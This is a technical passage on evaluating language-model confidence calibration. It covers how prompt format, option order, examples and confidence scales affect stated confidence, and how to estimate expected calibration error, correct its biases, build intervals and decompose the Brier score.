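Of the 18 published accuracies, 15 match multiples of 1/285 to the second decimal, which suggests that the test had only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.04, so most of the base models are close to the lowest ECE the test could measure. Most of the increases from tuning are far too large to be noise. The template's effect on any one model is less certain, though it goes in the same direction in all six.

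The paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options, but its figures don't fit that description. In its template, Gemma 3 4B answered 58.14% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.416. If the four probabilities sum to at most 1, the Brier score averaged over the options is at most 0.25 on a question the model gets right and 0.50 on one it gets wrong, so at this accuracy the overall score can't exceed 0.36. A nearly certain model scored only on its chosen answer would get about 0.42, so the figures probably come from chosen-answer scoring. The comparison between the three conditions holds under either scoring method.

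### Whose answer the model judges

A chat template also assigns each piece of text to a speaker. In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues took each of the four options in turn and wrote it either into the assistant's turn, as if the model had given that answer, or into the user's turn. They then measured the model's confidence in the answer by P(True), by a stated percentage, and by a verbal scale with seven steps from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer stood in the assistant's turn:

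| Measure | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Verbal scale | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would produce the opposite. Confidence was too high in both cases. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, their sum averaged roughly 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn.

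This experiment counts all four options equally, so three quarters of the judged answers are wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence also lowers ECE. For the open models' percentages and verbal ratings, ECE fell by nearly as much as confidence did, which is what a uniform downward shift in confidence would produce. The answers a model would choose itself are right far more often, so the same shift could turn overconfidence into underconfidence on those answers.

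The prompts differed in wording as well as in speaker. One asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct, and the other asked about "the answer". The effect also appeared in tasks with a single answer per question, where P(True) was higher for the assistant's answer by 0.195 on GSM8K, 0.094 on TruthfulQA and 0.075 on MMLU without options.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking for a confidence. Evaluators should at least report where they put the answer. Across the six chat models, the average ECE of P(True) was 0.272 in plain text. The chat template raised it to 0.288 when the answer was in the assistant's turn and lowered it to 0.190 when the answer was in the user's turn.

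### Option order and letter preference

Many models favour particular letters on multiple-choice tests. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they moved every correct answer to the same letter and measured accuracy again (in percent):

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
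|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

A model might be biased toward certain letters or toward the positions they mark. Zheng and colleagues tested this by shuffling the letters, so that the first option could be labelled C, for example, and in a separate test by removing them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions of the right answer was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. Letters therefore caused most of its bias, although some other models were also clearly biased toward certain positions.

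Their correction method, PriDe, treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of a preference for that letter and a belief about the option it labels:

$$P(\text{letter } d \mid \text{order}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option shown at } d)$$

Suppose a model's belief in options W, X, Y and Z is 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and its preference for the letters A to D is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Rotating the options gives these results:

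| Options at A, B, C, D | Chosen option | Confidence | Probability of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | W | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Z, W, X, Y | W | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Y, Z, W, X | W | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| X, Y, Z, W | X | 0.545 | 0.227 |

The model's belief about the options stays the same in every order, but its confidence changes, and in the last order it picks a different answer. PriDe estimates the letter preference by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and averaging each letter's log-probability over the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so the beliefs contribute equally to every letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the preference. PriDe then divides the letter probabilities on the other questions by the estimated preference.

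Letter preference persists in newer open-weight models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 of them on 12 benchmarks. On tests with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter held the right answer. PriDe reduced this range to 9.6 points but hardly changed how many questions got different answers when the options were reordered.

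Another method runs each question with its options in the given order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. This reduced the range to 8.2 points and made answers change less often. But accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so a stable answer isn't necessarily correct.

Ok and colleagues also found that answers changed mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Order effects may therefore distort the low and middle parts of a reliability diagram more than the top. They may also be hard to detect in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four API models in which position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

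Two-option tasks have the same problem. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in one dataset. Replacing the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag" reduced this to 33%, and rewording the instruction reduced it to 49%.

### Solved examples in the prompt

Examples can change accuracy and confidence by different amounts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, gave the base model LLaMA 30B between zero and eight solved examples. They drew new examples for each test question and repeated every experiment ten times. The table shows the average ECE, with accuracy in brackets:

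| Dataset | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.083 (61%) | 0.163 (93%) | 0.112 (96%) | 0.080 (96%) |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.261 (37%) | 0.043 (83%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.047 (86%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.048 (36%) | 0.232 (59%) | 0.283 (64%) | 0.289 (65%) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration tends to worsen with the first few examples and then improve. Calibration on SST-2 follows this pattern, but on AG News it improves immediately, and on CommonsenseQA it stays poor.

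The errors also differ in direction. With one example on SST-2, the model was wrong on 7% of the questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the 0.163. The rest is underconfidence, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The study defines confidence as the answer token's raw probability, so some of this underconfidence may be uncertainty about the answer's format. On CommonsenseQA, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, which tends to push the answer token's probability towards 1.

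Adding examples to the prompt helps partly because each one provides new information. On SST-2, LLaMA 7B had an accuracy of 95.4% and an ECE of 0.064 with eight different examples, compared with 82.0% and 0.111 with one example repeated eight times.

### Rewording the instruction

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) kept each question fixed and varied only the instruction, using ten versions such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They tested 11 models and 10 ways of measuring confidence on four sets of open-ended questions. Their robustness score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across the ten versions, averaged over the questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the score was 0.95 for sequence probability, 0.93 for P(True) and 0.98 for stated confidence.

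The typical change in confidence was therefore only 0.02 to 0.07, but the test probably underestimates the effect of wording, because the rewordings were mild and the score excludes any version that led to a different answer. A high score is also weak evidence of calibration, since a confidence that never changed would score a perfect 1. On PopQA, for example, stated confidence was very robust but had an ECE of 0.61.

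Larger changes to the prompt have larger effects. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four prompts. On SST-2, the gap was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 50 for Mistral 7B. Across ten chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict the gap. The largest gap, 92 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model, may partly be an extraction failure, because the scorer looked for the answer at the start of the reply.

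The prompt can also determine which answers have a stated confidence. With one of the quiz prompts, Mistral 7B gave a readable stated confidence for only 0.2% of its SST-2 answers. With most of the other prompts and datasets, at least 80% of answers had one.

A prompt that lowers ECE doesn't necessarily make confidence more informative. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five prompt styles for judging cause and effect, and none gave the best calibration for every model and dataset. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered one Gemma model's ECE on three datasets but did not consistently improve its AUROC.

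### The confidence scale offered to the model

If the model states its confidence as a number, the range of permitted numbers also matters. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six chat models for whole numbers on scales from 0–5 to 0–100 and converted them to values between 0 and 1. On the usual 0–100 scale, three numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

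All six models had their lowest ECE on the 0–20 scale, which Dai and Wang recommend as an alternative to 0–100. But their own check on MMLU shows that most of this advantage depends on how the analyst draws the bins:

| Model | Scale | ECE, bins of equal width | ECE, bins with equal numbers of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
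| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the 0–20 scale was better by only 0.003. It also did slightly better on a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so it may still have some benefit.

Unusual ranges worked badly. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models kept writing numbers near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On that scale, 90 converts to a confidence of only 0.75, compared with 0.90 on a 0–100 scale. On a 3–38 scale, Qwen3 30B wrote numbers clearly outside the range 21% of the time.

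### Errors that persist across prompts

A model can have a high ECE because one prompt suits it badly or because it is miscalibrated with almost any prompt. Averaging the ECE over several prompts doesn't distinguish these cases, because ECE has no sign. Suppose two models answer the same questions with five prompts, and with each prompt all their answers fall in one bin. The table shows confidence minus accuracy:

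| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Average | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.11 | 0.11 |
| Y | +0.15 | −0.10 | +0.12 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.02 | 0.11 |

Model X is consistently overconfident, so lowering its confidence by 0.11 would help with every prompt. Model Y's error depends on the prompt, so no single correction would help much.

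The five main models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on MMLU-Pro stated confidences 60 to 78 points above their accuracy, averaged over the prompts that gave enough readable numbers. All five were still overconfident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, so the overconfidence persisted across the prompts tested.

Zhang and colleagues found an error that was more specific to the prompt. They tried to correct Llama 2 7B's confidence on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by fitting a temperature. Fitting one temperature for each number of examples barely changed the average ECE, from 0.122 to 0.120, but fitting a separate one for each prompt reduced it to about 0.09.

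### Why averaging over prompts measures a different predictor

Instead of averaging the errors, a researcher might average the probabilities that the model gives each answer $y$ across $T$ prompts:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, t)$$

Averaging the probabilities from several prompts creates a new predictor, which can choose different answers and has its own accuracy and calibration. Its top probability cannot exceed the average of the top probabilities from the separate prompts, and it is lower whenever the top answer differs between prompts. In the example with rotated options, the model's average confidence was 0.562, but averaging the probabilities gives W, the leading option, only 0.482. Zheng and colleagues saw the same flattening in their experiments and compared the averaged predictor to a mixture of experts, with each option order as a separate expert.

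Averaging probabilities across prompts can hide overconfidence. Suppose two prompts always produce opposite answers on a two-option test, with a confidence of 0.90, and each prompt's answers are right half the time. Each prompt alone has an ECE of 0.40. Averaging gives both options a probability of 0.50, which brings the ECE to zero, but anyone using just one of the prompts still gets overconfident answers.

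Averaging across prompts can also make calibrated predictions underconfident. Suppose a model takes a two-option test under three prompts. Under each prompt, it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, with errors independent across prompts. Averaging the three predictions raises accuracy to 78.4% but lowers average confidence to 61.6%, so the ECE is 0.168.

Averaging predictions over several prompts may still work better than using one. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling answers over paraphrases of a question improved calibration, and that models trained on human feedback were especially sensitive to the prompt. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found lower calibration errors after averaging over 20 rewordings of instructions to robot-control models. These results support using several prompts in a deployed system, but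 they don't describe how well calibrated the model is with a single prompt.

To estimate the error for users who each send one prompt, the evaluator should compute ECE separately for each prompt and then average the values. Pooling all the answers in one reliability diagram can give a lower ECE, because overconfidence with one prompt can cancel underconfidence with another in the same bin.

### A procedure for testing several prompts

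1. Before running the test, write down every format: plain text or template, whose turn contains the answer, the wordings, the number of examples and the confidence scale.
2. Try the formats on separate questions and fix any that produce unreadable answers.
3. Shuffle the options separately for each question and use the same orders for every model. If the budget allows, run every rotation.
4. Draw several sets of solved examples and give every model the same sets.
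5. For each model and format, record accuracy, average confidence, ECE and the share of unusable replies.
6. Report the mean, lowest and highest ECE, and show whether confidence was above or below accuracy with each format.
7. When comparing two models, subtract their ECEs format by format and report how often each model did better.
8. If the study needs a single prompt, choose it on the separate questions.

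Some of the spread in step 6 is sampling noise, which can be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt when the test has few questions. The size of the noise can be estimated by repeatedly resampling the questions and scoring every format on each sample.

Choosing the prompt with the lowest ECE on the test questions would make the model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose ten prompts all have a true ECE of 0.10, and the measured values have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest measured value would average about 0.085. The bias grows with the number of prompts, so a model tested with many prompts could appear better calibrated than an equally well-calibrated model tested with one.

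## Computing calibration error and correcting its biases

Once a study has a confidence and a verdict for every answer, computing the ECE takes a few lines of code. The result only estimates the true ECE, because measuring that would require unlimited questions and a separate bin for every confidence level. Random error in a small test biases the estimate upward, and wide bins bias it downward because errors inside a bin can cancel.

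### Why small tests give a high ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has $n$ answers in a bin, each with probability $p$ of being right. The share of right answers varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, this variation doesn't cancel out across bins. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.798, times the standard deviation:

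$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 250 questions in ten equal-sized bins, each bin holds 25 answers. If a perfectly calibrated model has an accuracy near 0.8 in every bin, the standard deviation of each bin's measured accuracy is 0.08, and the average gap between measured accuracy and confidence is 0.064. The bins have equal weight, so the measured ECE is also about 0.064, although the true value is zero. With the 14,042 questions of the MMLU test, the same model would get about 0.009.

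| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.090 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 14,042 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

Halving this noise takes four times as many questions. The table assumes an accuracy of 0.8 in every bin. If confidence were spread evenly from 0.6 to 1, the figure for 250 questions and ten bins would be 0.059 instead of 0.064.

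The bias shrinks as the true error grows, because a large gap rarely changes sign by chance. With 25 answers per bin and the same true gap in every bin, the average estimates are:

| True ECE | Average measured ECE |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.108 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 |

A small test therefore understates the difference between a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one. If a base model's true ECE is 0 and its chat version's is 0.10, the measured difference averages only 0.044.

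Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations. They also tested how reliably an evaluator could detect miscalibration at a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 samples, an evaluator could reliably detect only errors above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 samples.

### Why wide bins give a low ECE

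Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.72, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.98. The model is overconfident by 0.10 on the first half and underconfident by 0.10 on the second. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.85 would reveal the full error of 0.10.

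*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that, with unlimited data, a binned estimate of calibration error is never higher than the true error. In practice, it can be much lower. For an image classifier with corrected confidences, 15 bins gave an estimate of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

More bins reduce this cancellation but leave fewer answers in each, which increases the noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a limit on the combined bias for $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ questions:

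$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}$$

Here $L$ caps how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. The first term comes from the width of the bins and the second from sampling noise. The best $B$ grows with the cube root of $n$, which is about 6 for 250 questions, 10 for 1,000 and 24 for 14,042. These values are only starting points, because the result gives only the rate of growth and the best $B$ also depends on $L$. Even with the best $B$, cutting the limit to a tenth takes a thousand times as many questions.

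Because the two biases work in opposite directions, the measured ECE can be above or below the true value. A researcher who sees the ECE rise after adding bins can't tell from that alone whether the extra bins exposed real errors or added noise.

### Equal-width and equal-sized bins

Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into intervals such as 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, while equal-sized bins each hold the same number of answers. The choice between them matters most when confidence scores cluster near the top of the scale.

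Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers have a confidence above 0.9. Ten equal-width bins put all 900 in one bin and spread the other 100 across the rest. If half of the 900 have a confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.88, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 1, the gap between the bin's average confidence and its accuracy is 0.01, but the average error is 0.03. Ten equal-sized bins would divide the 900 answers among nine bins and could separate the two halves.

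Roelofs and colleagues compared the methods on data simulated to match ten image classifiers, and equal-sized bins consistently had the smaller bias. The advantage was greatest where the confidences were most concentrated. The simulations didn't include chat models, but many chat models also have confidences bunched near 1, so equal-sized bins are a reasonable default for token probabilities.

Bins with equal numbers of answers work less well for stated confidence. If a model states 95% confidence on 400 of 1,000 questions, bins of 100 would split those 400 answers arbitrarily. Giving each stated value its own bin avoids this and also prevents overconfidence at one value from canceling underconfidence at another. Rare values then have very small bins, so the calibration error still needs correcting for noise.

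### Subtracting the noise

Correcting the bias is easiest for squared calibration error, which averages the squared gaps instead of the absolute ones. In a bin with $n_b$ answers and an accuracy of $\text{acc}_b$, noise adds about $\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)/n_b$ to the squared gap. The debiased estimator, which *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* takes from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of this amount:

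$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2-\frac{\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

Suppose a bin has an average confidence of 0.80, and 18 of its 25 answers are right, for an accuracy of 0.72. The gap is 0.08 and its square is 0.0064. Subtracting the correction, 0.72 × 0.28/24 = 0.0084, leaves −0.0020. Noise alone could easily have produced this gap. With 2,500 answers and the same accuracy, the correction would be only 0.0001, and almost the whole squared gap would remain.

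The paper proves that with the correction, the number of questions needed for a given relative precision grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself. The corrected total can be negative for a well-calibrated model. Researchers should keep these negative values when averaging over datasets or prompts, because replacing them with zero brings back some of the upward bias.

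This formula requires at least two answers in each bin. *h-calibration* (2025) doesn't apply the correction to equal-width bins, because nearly empty bins make the correction unstable.

Squared error also has a different scale from ECE. If half of a model's answers have a gap of zero and half have a gap of 0.20, the ECE is 0.10, but the square root of the squared error is 0.14. With the same bins, the square root is never smaller than the ECE, so a study shouldn't compare one model's ECE with another's root squared error.

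### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different correction, which they call the sweep. It starts with two equal-sized bins and adds one at a time until accuracy in some bin is lower than in the bin below it. It then uses the largest number of bins reached before that drop. The idea is that a model's accuracy should normally rise with its confidence, so a drop is probably noise from bins that are too small.

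In the simulations based on real classifiers, the sweep's average bias was about a third smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-sized bins, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues also used each measure to choose a method for correcting a classifier's confidences. The sweep led to the right choice for seven of ten classifiers, and the usual ECE led to it for three.

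*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for language models. The sweep needs more care with these models, because the argument that accuracy rises with confidence applies to models trained to maximise the likelihood of the data. Roelofs and colleagues note that other kinds of training can break this pattern. If a chat model's answers at 100% confidence really are less accurate than those at 95%, the sweep treats the drop as noise and may stop with too few bins.

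### Measuring without bins

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, remove the bins altogether. They sort the answers by confidence, calculate verdict minus confidence for each, and multiply each result by the next one in the list:

$$\text{rankECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-c_i)(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is calibrated, neighbouring errors are unrelated and their products average to zero. If it is overconfident at some level, neighbouring errors there tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive.

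The five answers in the first section had an ECE of 0.29. In order of confidence, their errors are −0.45, 0.30, 0.15, −0.90 and 0.05. Multiplying each error by the next gives four products that sum to −0.27, and dividing by the five answers gives a rankECE of −0.054. This is no sign of miscalibration, and the ECE of 0.29 could well be noise.

On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. Chatterjee and Barber tested it on four classifiers that rate product reviews as positive or negative. RankECE came closer than the binned estimates to a reference value computed from 50,000 reviews. Ten bins worked well for two classifiers but not consistently for the other two. Using one bin for every 20 answers gave a persistent upward bias, because each bin still held only 20 answers as the sample grew.

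The basic formula assumes that no two confidences are equal, so it must be modified for stated percentages, which can tie. Every method needs some assumptions about the data. Chatterjee and Barber cite a proof that for any estimator, some data distribution makes its average estimate substantially wrong, however large the test. Accuracy could jump up and down between neighbouring confidences, and a finite sample might never show it. In practice, researchers assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

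### A confidence interval for the squared error

A corrected estimate still varies from one sample of questions to another. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) provides an interval for it. A special method is necessary because the estimate's random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a miscalibrated model but faster for a calibrated one, whose true calibration error is zero.

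For chosen-answer confidence on a test with $K$ options, the 90% interval works as follows:

1. For each answer, calculate $u$, the verdict minus the confidence.
2. Sort the answers into bins of equal width $w$.
3. For each bin with at least two answers, calculate $\bigl[(\sum u)^2-\sum u^2\bigr]/(n_b-1)$. Add the results and divide by the total number of answers, $n$. This gives the corrected squared error $T$. Replace it with zero if it is negative.
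4. Let $g_b$ be the average and $v_b$ the variance of $u$ in bin $b$. Calculate
$$\hat\sigma^2=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}g_b^4-\Bigl(\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}g_b^2\Bigr)^2+4\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}g_b^2v_b$$
and let $s=\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
5. Set the upper limit to $T+1.645s$.
6. Set the lower limit to $T-1.645s$ if that is at least $T/2$. Otherwise use the smaller of $T-1.28s$ and $T/2$, but nothing below zero.
7. Include zero in the interval if $T<1.28\,\sigma_0/(n\sqrt{w})$, where $\sigma_0^2=2\int_{1/K}^{1}z^2(1-z)^2\,dz$. Otherwise leave it out.
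8. Take square roots to return to the scale of confidence.

Suppose a four-option test has 1,000 questions, $T$ is 0.0064 and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.064. Then $s$ is 0.0020 and the upper limit is 0.0097. Subtracting $1.645s$ from $T$ gives 0.0031, which is below $T/2$, so the lower limit is $T/2$, or 0.0032. Taking square roots gives an estimate of 0.08, with an interval from 0.057 to 0.099.

For four options, $\sigma_0$ is 0.244. With bins of width 0.05, the interval includes zero when the root squared error is below about 0.075 on a test of 250 questions, or below 0.010 on a test of 14,042.

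Sun and colleagues applied their method to the stated confidence of four chat models on 100 MMLU questions about business ethics. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECE was 0.373 for Llama 2 7B, 0.139 for Llama 3 8B, 0.090 for Qwen3 8B and 0.072 for Qwen3 14B. The new method detected significant miscalibration only in Llama 2. The other three may still be miscalibrated, because a test on 100 questions can miss errors large enough to matter.

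The theory assumes that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that the number of answers in every bin grows with the size of the test. Confidences bunched near 1, or at a few round numbers, fit the second assumption poorly. The theory also assumes that the model didn't see the test questions in training. When Sun and colleagues mixed training images into an image classifier's test set, the estimated error fell, and with training images alone it was close to zero. A chat model that has memorised part of a benchmark could look better calibrated there than on new questions.

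### What a bootstrap can and can't fix

Many studies use a bootstrap to put a range around ECE. They draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, then recalculate the ECE. Repeating this many times shows how much the ECE depends on which questions were in the test.

Bootstrapped ECE values have even more upward bias than the original estimate, because resampling adds about as much noise as the original test sample already contains. For the calibrated model with 250 questions, the measured ECE averages 0.064, but the bootstrap values average about 0.090. None of these values can be negative, so a percentile interval built from them will almost never include the true ECE of zero.

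The same problem affects the squared error. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have when the calibration error was small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval ran from 0.030 to 0.113, which suggests miscalibration, whereas the interval from their method ran from 0 to 0.083.

Simulating a calibrated model is a better way to judge whether an ordinary ECE could be due to chance. The researcher keeps the confidences and draws a new verdict for each answer, marking it right with probability equal to its confidence. Repeating this 1,000 times and calculating the ECE each time with the same bins shows the range of values that noise alone would produce. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a more general version, consistency resampling,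 which also resamples the confidences.

If the measured ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, noise is unlikely to explain it. Lane warns that a large enough test will reject perfect calibration for almost any real model, so the size of the error still matters.

A bootstrap is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Each resampled set should contain the same questions for both models, so that differences in difficulty affect them equally. The bias cancels in the difference between their scores only if it is similar for both. It would not cancel in the earlier comparison, where a true difference of 0.10 appeared as 0.044.

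### When a correct ECE is misleading

Even an exact ECE can mislead. The model from the first section that always reports 0.70 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.21 and its AUROC is only 0.50.

A second model might also be right on 70% of questions but vary its confidence. On half the questions its confidence is 0.95 and its accuracy is 90%, and on the other half its confidence is 0.55 and its accuracy is 50%. Its ECE is worse, at 0.05, but its Brier score (0.17) and AUROC (0.74) are better. Most users would prefer this model, because its confidence shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

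When confidence is saturated, meaning close to 1 on almost every answer, ECE mostly reflects the model's error rate. If a model always reports 1, the two are equal, so a model with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.30 and one with 90% accuracy has 0.10. The second looks much better calibrated, but neither model's confidence changes when it is wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns about the same effect when accuracy is high. A model that always reports 0.99 and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02.

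Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general formulas for a model with accuracy $a$ and a constant confidence $q$:

$$\text{ECE}=|a-q|\qquad \text{Brier}=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

When $q$ is above $a$, each extra point of accuracy lowers the ECE by one point. Across 40 averages for pairs of open-weight models, the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE had a correlation of −0.67.

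Researchers have proposed three ways to control for accuracy when comparing two models: using only questions where both models are right or both are wrong, reweighting one model's answers to match the other's accuracy, and having both models judge the same set of answers. The model with the lower ECE kept its lead under all three controls in only 28% of 120 comparisons.

These reversals don't necessarily mean that the original ECE was wrong, because reweighting can penalise a model for being both accurate and calibrated. Reweighting works as intended for the two saturated models. It lowers the better one's accuracy from 90% to 70% by giving each right answer a weight of 0.78 and each wrong answer a weight of 3, and both models then have an ECE of 0.30. But a model that always reports 0.90 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and the same weights would give it an ECE of 0.20.

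ECE is still useful in practice for comparing the saturated models, because the one with the lower ECE is more accurate and so less often misleads someone who trusts every answer. But its lower ECE isn't evidence that it is better at recognising its own mistakes.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can separate calibration from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Murphy's decomposition, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits it into three parts:

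$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The first part is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins, so it is high when confidence separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. The last part depends only on overall accuracy $a$. The four models from the previous examples have these values:

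| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.173 | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
| Always 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Always 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.090 |

The last model has the best Brier score, but its resolution is zero, so the Brier score alone isn't enough to compare models with different accuracies. The constant forecast described earlier scores $a(1-a)$, which is 0.090 for the last model and 0.210 for the second. The last model does slightly worse than this forecast, at 0.100, while the second does better, at 0.173.

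Real methods can also have nearly the same ECE but very different resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.043 for agreement between samples, and 0.037 for a signal from inside the model. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, but agreement between samples had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled results for each signal came from a different set of questions, which may explain part of the gap.

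The split also helps show which methods are worth refitting. Refitting can correct a calibration error, as the Pinocchio study showed, but it can't separate answers that share the same confidence. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), one group of methods had high resolution but poor Brier scores because of large calibration errors. Those methods are better candidates for refitting than methods with low resolution.

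The three parts add up exactly only if all the answers in each bin have the same confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence with ten bins, which is enough to hide a small difference between two methods.

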